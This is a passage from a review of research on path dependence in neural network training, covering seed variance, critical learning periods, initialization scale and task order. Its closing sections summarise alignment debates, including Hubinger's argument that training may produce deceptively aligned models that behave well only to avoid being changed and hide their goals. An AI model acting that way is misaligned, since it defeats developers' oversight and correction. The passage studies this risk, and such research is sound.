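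Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens on a two-dimensional map using UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. Early in training, the map was a thin band with little internal order. Different kinds of token, such as numbers and the beginnings and ends of words, then separated into regions. Tokens that an induction head could predict moved to one side between about steps 900 and 17,500, a period that mostly overlapped with the formation of the induction circuit. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off from the main band, which led Wang and colleagues to a previously unknown mechanism for counting them.

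The four seeds produced similar maps, with the same kinds of token in similar places. This is evidence that the seeds share a division of labour as well as a loss curve. The maps' long, thin shape is less informative, because a single direction, roughly the average susceptibility over all heads, accounted for 95% to 99% of the variance. UMAP can also distort distances between groups. With only four matching runs, another pattern could still occur in up to 53% of runs.

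### A billion weights and more

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the largest comparison of repeated pretraining. It covers ten models, each with 7 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens. All ten used the Llama 2 architecture and saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The table shows their final scores on four tests.

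| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 points |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 points |

The scores are close together, but this doesn't establish that the runs behave similarly, because they may get different questions right. If only one of two runs is right on each of D questions, and either run is equally likely to be the right one, their scores typically differ by about √D questions. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of 0.87 points is about 10 questions, so two runs' scores typically differ by about 14 questions. As a rough estimate, this would correspond to 200 questions that only one run answers correctly, or 18% of the test.

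Madaan and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints of each run and found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores improved. They did not compare the models' features or full predictions, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the runs followed the same internal path.

Other experiments at this scale used fewer runs or smaller models:

- **1.3 billion weights:** *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used eight seeds and 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag and the loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable.
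- **1.7 billion weights:** Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a presentation to the American Physical Society, compared models with different starting weights, data orders or subsets of the data. Their predictions differed but became more similar during training. The published abstract gives no figures.
- **3 billion weights:** *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to test whether training on artificial data first improves a model. The gains on HellaSwag appeared with every seed. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the ordinary models alone differed by 1.6 points.

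Smith and colleagues' result fits the slow convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw in larger Pythia models. Without figures for rare words or particular skills, though, the result doesn't show how complete the convergence was.

### Does a shared pretrained model keep runs together?

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a narrower task. All the runs start from almost the same weights, which might keep them close together. Pretraining made Kwok and colleagues' image classifier much less sensitive to small disturbances, but their results for language models were less consistent.

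The classic counterexample is a 2020 study by McCoy, Min and Linzen, who fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small output layer. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but it varied much more on sentences designed to expose a reliance on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the actor" doesn't imply "The actor thanked the judge", although both contain the same words. Accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%.

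Juneja and colleagues later asked whether such runs end in different basins. They fine-tuned text classifiers on several tasks and measured the loss barriers between runs. The runs fell into clusters that generalised differently, with barriers between clusters but not within them. Classifiers in one cluster behaved as if word order hardly mattered, while those in another relied on simple rules about sentence structure. The barriers between clusters, unlike those between reordered copies of a network, accompanied differences in what the networks had learned.

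More recent work on fine-tuning confirms that the seed matters, but it compares scores instead of basins. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied the data order and the starting values of LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model and keeps its original weights fixed. Scores varied between runs by about twice the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. A researcher who reports only the uncertainty from the test questions could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

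*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and tested them for human-like cognitive biases. The strength of the biases varied moderately between seeds, slightly more than scores on a general knowledge test did. Averaged over the seeds, the pattern of biases closely matched that of the original fine-tuned models, so the overall pattern was more repeatable than the strength of a bias in any one run.

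## Can a small change send training to a different solution?

Most comparisons of training runs vary only the seed, so they don't show what happens when someone deliberately changes the training. Even if a hundred seeds lead to the same solution, a different solution might be easy to reach on purpose.

### Why random seeds don't settle the question

AI alignment researchers discussed this distinction after Hebbar and Hubinger asked, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training. One commenter expected almost no sensitivity in most current architectures, because results usually replicate. Another replied that replication isn't enough to show this, because a simple change to the training could lead to a different outcome even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same one.

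The reply expressed this rarity in bits. One bit of selection halves the possibilities, so picking out an outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ takes:

log₂(10¹⁵) = 15 × log₂(10) ≈ 50 bits

We would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs with different seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing such an outcome. But a short instruction can supply all 50 bits at once. In a wide two-weight network with 50 neurons, each neuron goes to the positive branch with probability ½, so all of them do so in about one run in 10¹⁵. If we replace every starting weight with its absolute value, all 50 go there every time. In this example, the replacement changes the network's internal arrangement but not its function.

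The commenter's own example was a ReLU network, 500 neurons wide, that classified simple artificial data. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, changed the network's boundary between the classes. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps still affected the boundary at least 5,000 steps later. The demonstration was informal, and the commenter didn't measure how rarely ordinary runs produce that boundary, so the figure of 50 bits is only an illustration.

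A further reply accepted that a deliberate change could probably send training to a different solution, but rejected the term "path dependence" because the path hardly matters for runs drawn in the usual way. The disagreement is partly about words, since repeating training with different seeds tests path typicality, while the L1 example is about robustness to a particular change.

Small random disturbances can't settle the question either. Kwok and colleagues found that runs are very sensitive to them early in training, and *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same, but a disturbed run may be no more unusual than a run from another seed. It is more informative to change early training in a chosen way, then restore normal training and check which effects remain.

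### Critical learning periods

Kittens that can't see properly through one eye early in life may never develop normal vision in it, even if the eye later recovers. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for a chosen number of epochs, then on the original images for another 160.

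If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was higher than normal, up to three times as high. To find the most sensitive period, Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Late in training, the same blur had little or no effect.

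The kind of change mattered as well as its timing:

| Early training data | Effect after normal training |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Large loss of accuracy |
| Random noise instead of images | Smaller loss of accuracy |
| Images upside down | Almost none |
| Labels swapped between classes | Almost none |

Training on blurred images did more harm than training on noise, although noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images train the network to ignore fine detail, while noise doesn't train it to do anything that helps or hurts with real images.

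Achille and colleagues also used the Fisher information to measure how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. Summed over all weights, it is the average squared length of the gradient of ln p(y), where y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. This total rose quickly early in training and fell once accuracy levelled off, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. When they removed the blur early, the Fisher information moved from the last layer to the middle layers, but when they removed it late, the distribution across layers hardly changed. This fits the idea that the network had become less able to reorganise, but the evidence is only correlational.

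*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods even in linear networks with several input pathways, similar to two eyes, and reports that the effect grows with depth. The network with two identical inputs and chains of three weights shows how a critical period can arise. The chain for x₁ starts at 0.02 and the chain for x₂ at 0.01, so x₁ normally provides almost all of the output.

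Suppose we set x₁ to zero for 60 time units. If we do this at the start of training, the chain for x₂ overtakes the chain for x₁, and x₁ ends up contributing only about 0.1% of the output, even after it returns. If we do it after training has finished, the network learns to use x₂ in the meantime, but when x₁ returns, the two inputs contribute equally to the output. The interruption has a more lasting effect early on because the weights for x₁ haven't yet built up.

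### Can later training repair the damage?

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could overcome the deficit. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in a ResNet-18 but found that a different learning rate largely removed it.

The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch. After 140 epochs of blurred images, it would be about 0.0014, so the network would begin training on clean images with steps about 70 times smaller than at the start. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch to clean images, the accuracy gap almost closed. Higher restart rates gave better results, and restarting below the scheduled rate widened the gap.

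A falling learning rate can't fully explain critical periods, because Achille and colleagues also found them with a constant rate. Whether a network can recover may depend on how high that constant rate is.

Pawlak connected these results to warm-starting, which means training a network on part of the data before adding the rest. First training on only 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set, did more damage than the image corruptions. Resetting the learning rate closed this gap completely.

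But a network can recover its accuracy without returning to the usual solution. Pawlak also corrupted the images of only some classes during the first phase. Even after training on clean images, the network often mistook examples from the other classes for members of the affected ones. These errors are harder to notice because overall accuracy can remain high. Pawlak also found that changing the learning rate helped less in this case.

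A similar concern applies to pretraining. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues used the word "ossification" for pretraining that leaves a network less able to adapt to new data. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited this as evidence of high path dependence. Pawlak's results suggest that the learning rate after the switch could affect how rigid a network appears, but they come from image classifiers, which may not be a good guide to language models.

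### How long does the size of the starting weights matter?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, changed the starting point instead of the early data. They multiplied the random starting weights of image classifiers by 25 factors, from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained ten seeds at each scale. They averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale and took the difference between the best and worst averages. If this difference is zero, the starting scale no longer affects average accuracy.

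For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the spread in average test accuracy was 26.5 percentage points, from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The networks still classified over 99.5% of their training images correctly at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread essentially unchanged.

Other training methods reduced it:

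| Method | Spread with batches of 16 | Spread with batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |

The two-weight network helps explain why these settings matter more than the number of epochs. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so an imbalance between the starting weights never disappears. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and each step multiplies the imbalance by:

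1 − η²(1 − ab)²

If the learning rate η is small, this is extremely close to 1. It becomes exactly 1 when the network has learned the task, because ab is then 1. Random batches keep the error fluctuating, with a variance roughly proportional to 1/b for batches of b examples, so the imbalance can continue to shrink. After K steps, the total effect is of order:

η²K/b

A penalty of strength λ on large weights shrinks the imbalance at every step, even when the error is zero. Its total effect is of order ηλK, which can be much larger because it contains η only once.

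For SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, Das and colleagues estimate η²K/b at about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, too small to make much difference. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, it reaches 4.7 after 300 epochs. The penalty followed a similar pattern with batches of 128, where the spread was still 17.4 points when ηλK was 0.94 but less than 1 point when it was 4.7. Das and colleagues use these formulas, which come from simple models, as a guide and not as a theorem about residual networks.

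Batch normalization may also contribute. It rescales responses, so making a layer's weights 25 times as large leaves the function unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. The relative change in the weights at each step is then 625 times smaller. Larger starting weights therefore act partly like a much lower learning rate.

A standard, well-tuned version of SGD removed the spread in test accuracy and reached 94.2%. So the starting scale can have a lasting effect on accuracy, but ordinary training may erase it. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether the networks reached the same weights or features. Adam almost removed the effect of the starting scale in this experiment, but it made Kwok and colleagues' networks more sensitive to small disturbances. A training method can therefore make accuracy independent of the size of the starting weights and still send networks with nearby starting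 weights to different basins.

### Learning the same tasks in a different order

Training on the same data in a different order can change the result. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, step A moves it halfway to 1, and step B moves it halfway to −1. Doing A and then B leaves it at −0.25, while doing B and then A leaves it at 0.25. The last step has more influence, so a test of whether earlier training matters needs to give two networks the same final training.

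Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did this with small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits. Each pair started from identical weights:

1. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs, then 5 to 9 for ten epochs. The other learned the two groups in the opposite order.
2. Both networks then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same batches.

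Earlier training can also persist outside the weights, for example in the running averages of past gradients that many optimizers keep (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*). If an average retains a fraction β of its value at each step, the influence of an old gradient halves after ln(0.5)/ln(β) steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999. Mutlu reset the optimizer before the shared training so that only the weights could retain the effects of earlier training.

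Mutlu measured the difference in features as 1 minus the average CKA score of two hidden layers, so 0 means the features match. A pair of networks counted as matched in behaviour when both had at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 steps. At that point, their features differed by 0.139 on average, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers to about 3% of the test images.

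Longer training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 shared steps, it averaged 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference was growing.

The two networks in a pair differed more in their predictions than the small gap in accuracy suggests. After 10,000 steps, the 20 pairs had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, so the two networks could disagree on at most 2.9% of the images on average. They disagreed on 2.74%. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the two networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

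Further tests narrowed down the explanation:

- **Same labels in both phases:** one network learned upright digits and then digits rotated by 90 degrees, and the other learned them in the opposite order. After shared training on both kinds, all five pairs matched in accuracy, but their features still differed by 0.162. The effect therefore doesn't depend on learning separate groups of digits.
- **Information in the features:** Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen features. With 500 examples per digit, the two histories gave almost the same accuracy. With 25, they differed by about 1 percentage point, though this could be due to chance. Both networks therefore held similar information about the digits, despite arranging it differently.
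- **A different activation:** ordinary ReLU neurons can stop learning because their slope is zero for negative inputs. Leaky ReLU has a small slope there. It reduced the difference in features after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115, and the reduction appeared in all five pairs. The evidence is suggestive, since a standard statistical test gave p = 0.097.

The training history must have caused the differences, because everything else was the same within each pair. But Mutlu reports no comparison pairs that learned the tasks in the same order and differed only by a small random change. Kwok and colleagues found that small early disturbances can also lead to different features, so we don't know whether reversing the task order had a larger effect than any other early change. The experiment shows that shared training doesn't necessarily remove differences between features, but not that the features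 preserve a recognisable record of which task came first.

*Same features, different encodings*, a presentation to the American Physical Society, compared networks that grokked with networks whose training and test loss improved together. The tasks were modular addition, handwritten digits and a classification problem from physics. Both kinds of network learned the same features but encoded them differently.

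### Why alignment researchers disagree about path dependence

AI alignment researchers want to know whether they can predict or influence a model's behaviour in situations that its training didn't cover. Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence into eight properties that could vary separately:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | How much do models from different seeds differ? |
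| Sensitivity to the set-up | Do small changes to the training method matter? |
| Distinct clusters | Do models fall into a few types or vary continuously? |
| Stability of clusters | Does a run stay in its cluster after a small push? |
| Predictive power midway | Can we predict the final model by examining it halfway through training? |
| Sensitivity to early interventions | Can a small early change affect the final model? |
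| Survival of circuits | Do circuits that form early last until the end? |
| Closed-form inductive bias | Can we tell which solution training favours without following the order of learning? |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that a "general factor" links these properties, but they have no evidence for it. The argument about 50 bits is a reason to doubt it, because models from different seeds could be nearly identical even if an early intervention changes them greatly. Hebbar and Hubinger also leave open whether models that are more predictable from their own earlier checkpoints are less predictable from other runs.

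They give three possible reasons for high path dependence. Networks might have several stable ways of representing the world. Features that form early might reduce the loss enough to leave little gradient for alternatives, as the chain for x₁ leaves little for the chain for x₂. And training might have trouble building a long sequence of steps if the steps aren't useful on their own, much as SGD is slow to learn a staircase function with missing steps.

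They give three reasons why path dependence might be low. Late transitions such as grokking might wipe out early circuits, the data might strongly favour one way of representing the world, and low-loss paths might connect solutions that seem very different.

The practical consequences differ:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a model midway | The findings are likely to apply to the final model | Later training may replace what the inspectors found |
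| Intervening early | Small changes could have lasting effects | Later training would probably undo them |
| Consistency between laboratories | Small differences in method could lead to different behaviour | Similar methods should produce similar models |

High path dependence is therefore useful to a laboratory that wants to steer its model, but less useful to one that wants to repeat another laboratory's success. There may be an exception if changes that made a model less safe usually also made it less capable, because laboratories would then have a reason to copy a safe method closely.

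An early intervention could also fail when path dependence is high. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that extra training midway might add only a "shallow patch", which the rest of training removes. The experiments with blurred images give some support to this distinction between shallow and lasting changes, since deficits in low-level detail left lasting damage but turning the images upside down did not.

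### Deceptive alignment in both cases

A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. In a talk, Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that training would tend to produce such models whether path dependence is high or low. He assumed that the training is difficult enough to require a full understanding of what the developers want. Three kinds of model could then perform equally well:

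- **Internally aligned:** the model has the developers' goal as its own.
- **Corrigibly aligned:** its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it.
- **Deceptively aligned:** it has another long-term goal and behaves well in training to avoid being changed.

If path dependence is high, the result depends on which kind of model is easiest for training to reach. Hubinger supposes that a model starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, a game-playing model learned to move right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always on the right. To become internally aligned, a model would have to perfect its substitutes before it learned much about its own training. He considers this unlikely, because each improvement to the substitutes helps less than the last. To become corrigibly aligned, a model would need an exact link to its knowledge of what the developers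 want, and refining that link could also take many steps.

In his view, the deceptive route is shorter. If a rough goal becomes a long-term one, a model that understands its training can infer that performing well now will help it later. Its performance improves at once, and training then does little to correct the goal, because almost any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour.

If path dependence is low, the route doesn't matter, and Hubinger asks which solution is simplest. Few goals match what the developers want, but many other long-term goals would lead to good behaviour in training, so a deceptive model could have a very simple goal. Such a model would need more computation, because it would have to work out each time why it should behave well. But Hubinger doubts that training for speed would help, because models chosen for speed tend to perform worse on new data.

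Hubinger doesn't claim to know how strongly training favours deception. If the other models had a disadvantage of 10 bits, the odds against them would be about 1,000 to 1, and choosing the best of 1,000 runs might be enough. A disadvantage of 10,000 bits would require a very different training method. Choosing between runs would also require a way to recognise a good model, since all three kinds behave the same in training.

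The answer affects when researchers should look inside a model. Hubinger argues that, if path dependence is high, they could examine and correct the model's rough goals early, before it has any reason to hide them. Training against signs of deception after a model has become deceptive might only make it better at hiding.

### Objections

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but his evidence is limited. He cited grokking on modular addition, but networks that learn this task still differ in the frequencies they use, and possibly in their algorithms. He also cited Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling, which doesn't test whether a deliberate change to training would lead to a different solution.

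He may also understate what a deceptive model needs in his simplicity argument. To behave well in training, the model has to find its knowledge of what the developers want and act on it. A corrigibly aligned model has to do much the same. If so, having a simpler final goal gives the deceptive model less of an advantage.

The argument also treats high and low path dependence as two separate cases. Hubinger acknowledges that there are cases in between, and that a model might be predictable both from its early training and from other runs. Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that path dependence probably varies between training methods. If so, developers can partly choose how path-dependent training is. The results from Das and colleagues support this for one narrow property, since changing the optimizer, learning rate or weight penalty determined whether the starting scale still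 mattered.

One commenter also pointed out that large systems use the optimizer AdamW with weight decay, so theories about plain SGD may not apply to them. Another noted that low path dependence is hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on almost every input.

Another objection is that models can influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. A commenter expected this to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. For example, suppose a model has seen one example in each of two equally good styles, and it generates new examples one at a time, choosing each style in proportion to its share so far. After many examples, the shares settle, but the final share of either style is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If 10,000 examples instead came from a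 fixed source that used both styles equally, the share would almost always be within 1 or 2 percentage points of 50%.

Early changes also matter much more than later ones in such a feedback loop. One extra example at the start raises the average final share of its style from 50% to 67%. After 1,000 examples split equally between the two styles, one more raises that average by only 0.05 percentage points. Real reinforcement learning can correct some of these differences because it rewards better results, but it won't necessarily correct those that don't affect the reward.

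Hubinger said, when asked, that his argument would stay basically the same for models that influence their later training. He counts everything before a model can take a catastrophic action as training and everything after as deployment. That definition may preserve his conclusion about deception, but it doesn't show that different runs would develop alike. Experiments on fixed sets of images or text can't show this either, because the networks in them don't affect what they learn from next.
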